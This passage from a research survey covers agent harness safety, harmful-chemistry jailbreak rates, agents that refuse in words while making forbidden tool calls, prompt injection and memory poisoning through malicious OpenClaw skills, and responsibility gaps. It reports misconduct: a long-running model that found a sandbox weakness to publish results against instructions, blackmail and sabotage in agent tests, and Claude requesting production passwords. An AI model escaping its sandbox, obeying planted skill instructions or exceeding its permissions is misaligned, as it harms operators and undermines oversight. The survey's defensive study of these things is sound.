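- In a ReAct loop, the model reasons, can call a tool, reads the result and continues for up to five rounds.
- In the critic harness, a second call to the same model checks the first answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the model can then revise it once.
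- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers in a final call.

The items tested for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and refusal. A model did well on refusal if it turned down dangerous requests and answered harmless ones that sounded dangerous. The table shows the percentage of safe answers each model gave when called directly, and how many percentage points that figure changed in each harness.

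| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy items) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

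Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat an average change of less than two points as negligible. The changes with the ReAct loop and the critic were both within that limit. With map-reduce, the score fell by 7.3 points, which amounts to about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Map-reduce changed the average score on the sycophancy items by only 0.4 points, but some models changed much more, in opposite directions. The rate at which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Gringras found a possible reason in the smaller questions the models wrote for themselves. Answers were more often sycophantic when those questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, which happened in half of Opus's items and a quarter of Llama's. This is only a correlation, and Gringras looked for it after seeing the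 results.

The critic's small average effect also combines a gain on some bias items with a larger loss on others. When the passage didn't contain the answer, and the correct response was that nobody can tell, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. When the passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

### Missing answer options

Three of the four tests were multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually omitted the answer options from its intermediate steps. In a sample of recorded runs, the options appeared in half of the prompts for the splitting step and in only 8 of the 423 calls that answered the smaller questions. The final call included the options again, along with the answers to the smaller questions, nearly all of which had been written without them.

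Gringras put the options back into every call for 200 of the bias and misconception items. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. GPT-5.2 recovered 40% of its loss, and Llama 4 recovered none of its own. Gringras also added an instruction to consider the options, so part of the recovery may come from that instruction.

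Question format affects scores even without a harness. Gringras gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% in multiple-choice form to 53.3% in open-ended form, and from 42.1% to 75.0% for Opus alone. Scores on bias and misconceptions rose by about five points, while scores on general knowledge fell by nine. Some of this may come from the scoring, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

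The 7.3-point fall is weak evidence that map-reduce undoes safety training, because much of it seems to come from the harness mangling the question. But anyone who deploys that harness still gets the worse answers, and real harnesses also drop parts of the user's message when they split up work or summarise a conversation.

Small design choices made a large difference. On 50 bias items with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce harness lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, included the original question in every call and lowered accuracy by 4 points. Instructions mattered more than the number of calls. A chain of four calls with mild instructions changed accuracy on bias items by less than four points in every model. When the same four calls contained aggressive instructions to look for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus)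 and 22.0 points (Mistral).

The near-zero result for the ReAct loop is weak evidence about an agent like OpenClaw. The loop's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question itself, and the models used them in about a quarter of the runs. It had no memory, email or shell. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points.

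### Science harnesses and harmful chemistry requests

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found much larger changes. They ran four GPT models in each of five existing harnesses for chemistry and biomedical research, and sent 50 requests for help in making chemicals more harmful. They sent each request three times and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer gave real help.

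They also used an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps rewording a request in response to the model's answers. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded when sent directly, followed by the percentage that succeeded under the adaptive attack.

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (bare model) | 2 / 56 | 4 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 4 / 2 |
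| CACTUS | 4 / 36 | 8 / 60 | 14 / 66 | 2 / 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 / 76 | 8 / 60 | 10 / 42 | 4 / 26 |
| Biomni | 24 / 76 | 14 / 56 | 8 / 50 | 4 / 28 |
| STELLA | 2 / 62 | 4 / 54 | 8 / 50 | 2 / 30 |
| DrugAgent | 72 / 58 | 50 / 38 | 28 / 28 | 4 / 8 |

With direct, undisguised requests, the effect depended on the combination of model and harness. DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's compliance rate from 2% to 72%, but STELLA didn't raise the rate for any model, and no harness raised it for GPT-6-Luna. Under the adaptive attack, all five harnesses made the three newer models more compliant, by 6 to 58 percentage points. GPT-5.2 was already easy to attack without a harness, and CACTUS lowered its compliance rate from 56% to 36%.

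The jump from 2% to 60% for GPT-5.5 is less dramatic than it looks, because the bare model was much easier to misuse than the 2% suggests. Lee and colleagues also tried two fixed ways of disguising the requests, and one of them succeeded on 26% of requests to the bare model. They ran the adaptive attack only once for each combination because of its cost, and it may have done unusually badly against the bare model. With the fixed disguise that had the 26% success rate, CACTUS made all four models safer, by 6 to 14 percentage points.

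A harness that makes a model better at chemistry does not necessarily make it more dangerous. STELLA raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on 50 hard science questions from 62% to 76% and left its rate of harmful answers to direct requests unchanged. DrugAgent lowered accuracy to 28% and produced by far the most harmful answers.

GPT-6-Luna's 4% stayed steady in DrugAgent even though the model refused far less often. A keyword check found that the bare model explicitly refused 46% of direct requests, compared with only about 9% in DrugAgent. Harmful help barely increased, possibly because the model's answers were incomplete or wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that such errors won't remain a reliable safeguard as models improve.

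Three judges, all running on GPT-5.5, decided whether each answer advanced the harmful request. No chemist checked the answers, so the figures measure apparent help, and some of the chemistry may not work. Still, the largest changes are too big for a few misjudged answers to explain.

Lee and colleagues switched off parts of two harnesses to look for the cause of the increase. With GPT-5.5, the adaptive attack succeeded on 54% of requests in the full STELLA harness, 52% without its external tools and 56% without its memory. In Biomni, the rate was 56% with tools and 60% without them. This suggests that most of the increase came from something else, such as the instructions or the repeated calls. But removing one part can change how the rest works, so the researchers treat these tests as exploratory.

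### Refusing in words, acting through tools

Both of those comparisons scored what the model wrote. An agent can also write a refusal and carry out the request anyway.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote each harmful request in three versions, one for plain chat, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools and added pressure. The requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law. A program then checked each tool call against 20 rules, such as a ban on placing an order without the required approval. The calls were never executed.

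| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe tool call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The last column covers the version without added pressure. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often as Llama. Command R's figure is low partly because it rarely used tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

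A safety reminder in the system prompt helped some models a great deal. Compared with a neutral prompt, it cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's rate was still 39%, down from 63%.

Gupta and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside the models that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and is linked to refusal. This signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and in all five a weaker signal was associated with more unsafe tool calls. Restoring the signal to its strength in chat prevented 13% of Llama's unsafe calls and 90% of Gemma's, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. So the weaker signal partly explains the unsafe calls, but other causes must contribute.

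The chat versions didn't mention tools, while the other versions explicitly asked for particular ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the wording. The models were also fairly small and were released between 2024 and 2025.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had already found the same problem in larger commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They compared what each agent wrote with the tool calls it made in the same run. The agents had simulated tools for tasks such as handling patient records, and most of the requests tried to make them misuse these tools. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7% of Claude's. Even when the prompt contained a safety reminder, all six models sometimes refused in writing while making a forbidden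 call, in 219 of about 4,500 runs.

The researchers scored the final message, after all the tool calls had ended. A model may therefore have looked up the records before refusing. Refusing at that point is still better than passing the records on, but if the forbidden action is a payment, a refusal after it is too late to prevent it.

The system prompt had a large effect here too. GPT-5.2 avoided every forbidden call in 31% of runs with a neutral prompt, 73% with a safety reminder and 16% with encouragement to use tools. Claude's figures were 80%, 95% and 74%. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to the 74% of neutral-prompt runs in which it made no tool calls. In most of these scenarios, however, not using the tools was the right choice.

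In runs where the harness blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted them about as often as before but leaked less private data. In one run, Claude relied on this barrier. It identified the prompt as an attempt to manipulate it and wrote that it would not help bypass security, but then requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission." The controls blocked the request. A default OpenClaw installation runs shell commands without approval, so there might be nothing outside the model to stop such a request.

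### Why the results differ so much

A harness changed the average by less than one point in two of Gringras's three comparisons and by as much as 70 points in one of Lee and colleagues' combinations. These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things.

Only one of Gringras's four tests involved requests for dangerous help. On that test, map-reduce lowered Llama 4's refusal of unsafe requests from 94.4% to 83.2%, even though the average score improved because models refused fewer harmless requests. The same harness can make a model more biased but less willing to help with a poisoning, so a single safety score for an agent isn't very informative. Gringras estimated that a combined score's reliability for ranking the models across tests and harnesses was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.88.

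The harnesses also differed. Gringras used generic ones with few instructions about the subject, while the science harnesses come with instructions and tools for answering chemistry questions. The harmful requests were also chemistry questions, so a model that had just received pages of text about solving such problems may have been more likely to answer them, though no experiment here tested that explanation.

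The scoring method can even reverse a result. When Gringras used a keyword search to detect refusals, DeepSeek appeared to become 14.2 points worse at handling borderline requests, but with a language model as judge, it appeared to become 3.6 points better. Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal for GPT-5.6-Luna in STELLA with one of the fixed disguises. The harness looked four points safer when they averaged the three attempts, but four points less safe when they counted a case as a success if any of the three attempts succeeded.

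Lee and colleagues used 50 requests, so a change of two percentage points is a single request, and the small differences in their table mean nothing by themselves. Gringras's sample is large enough to detect small changes, but the harness was simple and didn't resemble a commercial agent. None of these studies separated the effects of instructions, tools, memory and repeated calls well enough for a builder to know which part to change.

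### Whether safety training carries over

An agent may be unsafe because its provider trained the model to behave well in chat and that training didn't carry over to agent tasks. Gringras cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that safety training based on human ratings did not prevent broad misbehaviour once the model moved from chat to agent tasks.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour used conversations without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this gap largely explains why Claude blackmailed an executive in the company's earlier experiment. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the training conversations, and the model improved faster on tests of agent behaviour, even though the tools were never useful for the request. The effect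 was small, and they don't report how much of it came from each change.

The same researchers also found evidence that training a model on chat can change how it behaves as an agent. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations, without tools or agent tasks, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. The rate of misbehaviour in agent tests, including blackmail and sabotage, fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on examples of agents behaving well in very similar tests only reduced it to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn the reasons for good behaviour, because reasons apply in situations that the training didn't include.

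*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the general argument for doubting such transfer. A test question might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to work out the same fact from a stream of office messages that also includes lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. It could do anything its tools allow, instead of choosing between two answers, and each action would change what it read next. An answer to the test question predicts the agent's behaviour only if none of these differences matters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that training on such questions has the same weakness.

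The same reasoning applies when a model moves from one harness to another. A provider may train its model with one set of tools and prompts, and a builder may use quite different ones. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help in 2% of cases in the STELLA harness and 72% in the DrugAgent harness. Training can also fit a test too closely. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like its blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone afterwards. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

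None of this proves that training fails to transfer. Training clearly did transfer in the advice conversations, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the question is open.

### Failures that take hours to appear

Most of these experiments lasted a few model calls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that appeared only when a model worked for much longer. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model it had trained for long tasks. The model behaved in ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

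In one case, a model was told to post results only on Slack, but a public benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the results on GitHub. A ten-minute test would not have recorded the violation.

OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them specifically to remember helped. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, because steps that look acceptable individually may not look acceptable together. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad behaviour, and the company judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor. It published no failure rates. It also compared different models,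 so the account is evidence about the length of tests, not the effect of a harness.

### What a test of the bare model can tell a builder

A provider's test gives a builder a baseline, which can show whether the bare model already helps with harmful requests before the builder adds anything. The baseline also helps to locate a fault. Lee and colleagues needed one to tell that GPT-5.2 was already vulnerable to the adaptive attack before they put it in a harness.

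A model's baseline doesn't predict how a particular agent built on it will behave. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna gave harmful help with 2%, 4% and 4% of direct requests, which gave a builder no reason to choose one over another. In DrugAgent, the figures were 72%, 50% and 4%. A harness can also nearly eliminate a clear difference between models. In Gringras's tests, Opus 4.6 led Llama 4 by 18 points when the models were called directly, but by less than 2 points under map-reduce.

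As expected from the theorem about safe parts, some failures occur only when a model is combined with a harness. A bare model has no credentials to misuse, no permissions to exceed, and no component that could lose its instructions when summarising them.

Lee and colleagues recommend testing both the bare model and the assembled agent, and repeating the tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or control software change. The experiments on tool calls show that these tests need to record what the agent tries to do as well as what it writes.

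Rare failures take many tests to find. If an agent passes all of 50 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a builder would need about 3,000 tests with no failures.

Short tests are cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in model fees for more than 17,000 runs. Tests that last for days cost far more. An OpenClaw agent's memory and skills also change while it runs, so a good result may no longer describe the agent a month later.

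## Risks from third-party skills and stored memory

The experiments so far mostly used modules whose authors meant no harm. But an OpenClaw operator can also install a skill that a stranger has only just published, and some of these strangers publish skills in order to steal.

### How a skill differs from an ordinary software package

Criminals have long hidden malware in the code packages that programmers install from public registries. Such a package usually runs when someone installs or loads it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that a malicious skill instead acts while the agent is doing a job for its user, so theft can look like part of the job. For example, reading a stored password can look like logging in, and copying files can look like gathering background information.

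A malicious skill doesn't have to contain any code. When the model opens SKILL.md, the skill author's text enters the context alongside the operator's instructions. The agent then acts with access to the operator's files, shell and logged-in accounts. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that an attacker using this method doesn't need a conventional software exploit.

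This is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which text gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority over the agent. It works because the model receives instructions and information as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in January 2026 an attacker put an instruction in the title of a bug report. An automated Claude session that sorted reports for the coding assistant Cline read the title. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got OpenClaw installed on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

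Malicious instructions are harder to defend against in skills than in emails. A model can learn to distrust any instruction in an email, but the operator installed the skill so that the model would follow it. The server agent's cloud skill might contain forty useful steps and one that sends the account key to the skill's author, and the model would have to notice that this step doesn't belong.

### Cisco's test

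In January 2026 Chang, Narajala and Habler, security researchers at Cisco, ran a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw. The skill instructed the agent to run a command that silently sent data to a server controlled by the skill's author. It also contained a prompt injection meant to make the agent bypass its safety guidelines and run the command without asking. Cisco's scanner reported nine problems, two critical and five of high severity. Somebody had also inflated the skill's popularity until it ranked first in the registry.

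The test shows that such an attack can work, but not how often. It covered one skill, and Chang and colleagues do not say which underlying model they used or how many times they ran the test. Another model might have refused. Cisco sells AI security products and used the test to introduce its scanner, although the scanner is open source.

### How ClawHub checks skills

ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, had few defences at first. In early February 2026 anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish a skill, and OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026) describes a rule that hid a skill after more than three user reports. On 1 February the security company Koi disclosed a large malware campaign on the registry. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to one account. The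 skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Many had names similar to those of popular skills.

Later that month ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus engines. VirusTotal also used a language model to analyse each whole package and summarise what it would do. ClawHub automatically approved skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned all active skills daily. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a skill with harmful instructions in ordinary English may contain no virus to detect.

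Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One evaded the scanners with a file too large for many of them to process. Another used the same bait as the February campaign and still had a "Pass" label. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

In June ClawHub added SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA that examines a skill's instructions and the authority it requests. Each skill also received a card describing what it does and where it came from. ClawHub checks these cards instead of relying on the publisher's description (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks*).

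By late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed SkillSpector, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and ClawHub's own review, ClawScan. VirusTotal, which was on the list in July, no longer appeared. ClawScan checks whether a skill's powers fit its stated purpose. The audit rates how much power the skill has separately from what the user should do, so a legitimate publishing tool can get the label "Review". OpenClaw warns that even a "Pass" is no guarantee.

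Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can still publish skills on ClawHub, though moderators can hide skills and ban accounts. ClawHub doesn't fix third-party skills, and OpenClaw's *Security* directs anyone who finds a flaw in a skill to the skill's publisher.

### How many skills are malicious

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious run from about one in 600 to one in six, mainly because researchers counted different things at different times. The highest is from the security company Bitdefender, which reported in early February 2026 that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) summarises two academic counts, one of skills with security weaknesses and one of malicious skills. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published the registry's own verdicts on skills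 in *ClawHub Security Signals*. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and NVIDIA, which makes one of its scanners.

| Count | Sample | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Company audit during the malware campaign | 341 malicious (11.9%) |
| Academic count of weaknesses, published by January 2026 | 31,132 skills from public registries | Code analysis with help from a language model | 26.1% with at least one vulnerability |
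| Academic count of malicious skills, published by June 2026 | 98,380 skills from public registries | Running skills and observing them | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 ClawHub skills | Automated verdict, nearly always by GPT-5.5 | 206 malicious (0.3%), 37.8% suspicious |

The 26.1% figure refers to vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit and are often honest mistakes. Cisco quoted the figure alongside its own test, but other researchers produced it.

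The definitions of "malicious" differ too. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that researchers confirmed each of the 157 cases by running the skill. This is strong evidence that those skills are malicious, but tests can miss skills that hide their behavior when observed, so the true number is probably higher. The registry's 206 include a browser tool that openly helps its user get around bot detection, which may not harm the person who installs it. "Suspicious" means only that someone should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with that label came from a known OpenClaw maintainer.

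An operator who installed 20 skills at random would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill if the 0.16% rate is right, and a 92% chance if Koi's rate is right. Operators don't choose skills at random, though. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads. One malicious skill near the top could therefore reach more people than hundreds of obscure ones, which is why attackers inflate rankings.

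A few large campaigns also dominate the totals. *MalSkillBench* collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories. Of these, 247 targeted cryptocurrency, and 78% of that group came from one account. Of the 703 skills, 86% required the user or agent to install fake extra software first. Most of these attacks therefore used an agent to deliver conventional malware, which antivirus tools have some chance of catching.

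### Instructions that stay in memory

Suppose a malicious skill tells the server agent to record in MEMORY.md that copies of all invoices go to an outside bookkeeping address. The operator grows suspicious the next day and deletes the skill, but the note remains, and the harness loads it into later sessions alongside her $200 limit. Those sessions don't show where the note came from, so it looks like one of the operator's own decisions.

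Text planted in an agent's memory can keep influencing the agent long after its source has disappeared. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) call this memory poisoning in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*. The text can come from a skill, a web page or an email. It may also outlast a real restriction that the operator gave only in conversation, because compaction can remove that restriction.

Attackers have used other parts of the agent in the same way. Two skills in the *MalSkillBench* collection redefined the agent's identity and purpose. Unit 42 reports that some skills in the February campaign created a scheduled job that kept the attackers' connection open after the user removed the skill. An operator who finds a bad skill therefore also has to check the memory files, persona file and scheduled jobs.

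These cases show that attackers try to make their instructions last, but they don't show how often models save such text or obey it later. Even a low rate could be enough for an attacker, because the harness reloads the planted line in every main session, giving the model another chance to obey it each time.

### Reviewing and signing skills

The registry is best placed to review skills because it sees each one before users do, but its review can miss malicious skills and raise too many false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. At those rates, in a hypothetical registry of 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, the scanner would catch 146 malicious skills and raise about 55,000 false alarms. Only about one flagged skill in 380 would be malicious. The 60 harmless skills may not be typical, but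 even a much lower false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than malicious skills caught.

Scanners also disagree. Xiong and Zhang found that the three ClawHub was using in June gave conflicting verdicts on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Two people with security experience then reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged 61% of the skills they thought needed human review, and the worst flagged 22%. About a quarter of the skills no scanner had flagged also needed review. These percentages apply only to a pool of 276 skills that the researchers could match exactly to archived files, and "needs review" is a broader category than "malicious".

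Koc and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills with a malicious verdict and SkillSpector only 7%, while SkillSpector flagged 75% of the suspicious ones. Some of this disagreement is useful because VirusTotal mainly looks for malware in files and SkillSpector for excessive authority in instructions, so a registry needs both.

A review also covers only what exists at the time. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how a security firm got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces in June. The skill directed agents to fetch further instructions from a web address, and the firm changed the content at that address after the skill had passed every check. Rescanning the skill wouldn't have detected the change, because the skill itself was the same.

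A digital signature would show who published a skill and that nobody had altered it since. When Koc and colleagues described ClawHub's checks, the registry had proposed signing but not introduced it. Signatures help against impostors, but they don't show that the signer is honest or still controls the account. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reported in November that attackers had used a stolen access token to put malware into 20 real developers' repositories. The campaign's fake skills included a genuine, validly signed program that loaded the attackers' code. One such skill was still available on another registry, skills.sh, with three "Pass" results.

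### Limiting what a bad skill can do

Narrow permissions reduce the damage when review fails. Only the operator knows which accounts her agent needs, but the harness developers have to give her a practical way to limit the agent to those accounts. Krebs cites Simon Willison's rule that an agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft.

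Operators can't easily avoid shell commands and network access when they use popular skills. Xiong and Zhang found text suggesting shell commands in 58% of the ClawHub skills they could read, and text suggesting network access in 57%. An operator who refused both would lose much of the registry.

Restricting an agent's permissions also doesn't prevent harm that needs no special access. Unit 42 found a skill, presented as a financial adviser, that fetched its product list from the publisher's website, where the publisher could change it at any time. The skill instructed the agent to recommend products only through links that earned the publisher a commission. An agent permitted only to read that page and answer questions would still have given the corrupted advice.

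A sandbox keeps a skill's commands away from the rest of the computer, but an OpenClaw operator has to turn it on herself. She can also add tools such as Cisco's open-source DefenseClaw, which builds on a sandbox and scanners. A sandbox doesn't protect anything the operator puts inside it, including the email access an agent needs to manage her email.

Sandboxes can also be badly built. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM Research attacked two commercial agent products in 2025 with the owners' cooperation. Both products ran the agents' code in containers with weak isolation, and the attackers could reach sensitive material from inside.

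### Tracking memories and asking people

Developers of a harness can record where each memory came from, as OpenClaw does for indexed entries. They can then keep text from untrusted sources out of lasting memory, and an investigator can find every entry that came from the same bad source. The operator can't easily add source records herself, because the software has to create them when the text arrives.

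A label recording where a memory came from doesn't show whether the memory is true. A trusted colleague can forward a malicious email, and the model may paraphrase it before saving it. Skills are a particular problem because they are local files that the operator chose to install, so a rule that distrusts anything from the internet may not apply to them.

Human approval is the last check, and the operator or someone she appoints has to provide it. OpenClaw's Skill Workshop lets users review and revise skills their agent proposes before those skills take effect. Approval works best when the harness shows the exact action and waits, but it works badly if the person sees something different from what the model reads. Eykholt and colleagues showed this with an assistant for fixing software bugs. They hid instructions in bug reports so that a person reading the normal page saw nothing unusual,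 while the assistant received the full text. The assistant's developers had treated a user's request for a fix as consent to everything the assistant did next.

Only the model provider can train the model to resist planted instructions. This training makes attacks less likely to succeed against any agent built on the model. The other defences limit the damage from attacks that still succeed.

### What openness adds

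Anyone can read a skill before installing it, and an operator can delete any line she dislikes from her copy. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, advises users to read skills before installing them. The library's maintainers publish their scanner's findings with a guide to common false alarms. Of the 11 skills with a critical finding, eight had an access key named in their own header. The maintainers consider this a known false alarm because such a skill uses its own key to call its own service. Users can check that explanation by reading the skills, which they could not do with a closed product.

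Openness has helped ClawHub too. Outside researchers discovered the February campaign and the five skills that got past the new scanners, and OpenClaw removed them. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had publicly shown how easy it was to plant a bad skill on ClawHub, became OpenClaw's lead security adviser. The IBM tests give little reason to think that closed development is safer, since the two commercial products had weaknesses similar to those of open-source agents.

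But few people seem to inspect the skills. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment. Only 1.7% had a comment, though people may have inspected skills without leaving any feedback. Outside inspection also became harder between March and July 2026, when the public archive of the registry's skill files went offline and ClawHub stopped showing the text of users' comments, so users could no longer read each other's warnings on a skill's page.

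## The responsibility gap, tested on real incidents

When a malicious skill steals a password, the skill's author is to blame, even if nobody can identify them. Blame is harder to place when nobody meant any harm. Suppose an agent publishes an attack on a stranger. The operator can say she never asked for it, the model provider can say it never saw the agent, and the harness developers can say they give their software away and don't know who runs it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no party seems fully answerable.

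### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004, when writing about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. The maker of an ordinary machine answers for its defects and the user answers for how they use it, because both can know what it will do. Neither can predict what a learning machine will do, and Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame people for actions they had too little control over. He thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is to blame for some of the harm they cause.

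An OpenClaw agent changes through its files rather than its model. These changes still make it hard to predict, as Matthias feared, but its operator can read the files and restore an earlier version.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson argued that each official is still responsible for their own contribution unless they have a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing, where many people write parts of the same system. She added three more barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

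Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that a language model makes the problem of many hands worse. The people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and drafted its guiding principles all shaped its judgement, but their work has merged into a single product. When the model fails, observers see only the model and conclude that it "went rogue". Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. Singhal thinks the machine now takes the blame instead, while the people behind it go unnoticed.

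Singhal wants to trace responsibility back through all these people. Taken literally, that would include everyone whose writing ended up in the training data, and such tiny shares of responsibility would be meaningless. Singhal also suggests, more usefully, holding people accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene, which would leave few contributors accountable.

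### Three complaints under one name

The term "responsibility gap" can refer to any of three complaints, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

| Complaint | In the server example | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody is to blame | The agent stops the wrong machine although every party took reasonable care | Insurance or a compensation fund |
| Blame is spread too thin | A vague instruction, a careless skill and an overeager model each contributed a little | Clear duties for each party |
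| The person to blame is out of reach | An anonymous stranger's skill deleted the data, or its author has no money | Ways to identify people, or somebody else who pays |

Matthias was concerned with cases where nobody is to blame, while Thompson and Nissenbaum worried about blame spread among many people. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) discuss an extreme case in which the responsible person is out of reach. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and is still running years after its owner's death, so there is no owner to pursue if it harms someone. They model their solution on maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or software.

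The comparison works only if the agent has something worth seizing. A ship is valuable and nobody can copy it, but an OpenClaw agent is mostly text files that its operator can copy in seconds.

### The argument and its critics

Applied to assembled agents, the argument for a gap goes like this:

1. A party is responsible for a harm only if it had control over what caused the harm and could have foreseen it.
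2. In an assembled agent, no party has enough control and enough foresight.
3. So no party is fully responsible for the harm.

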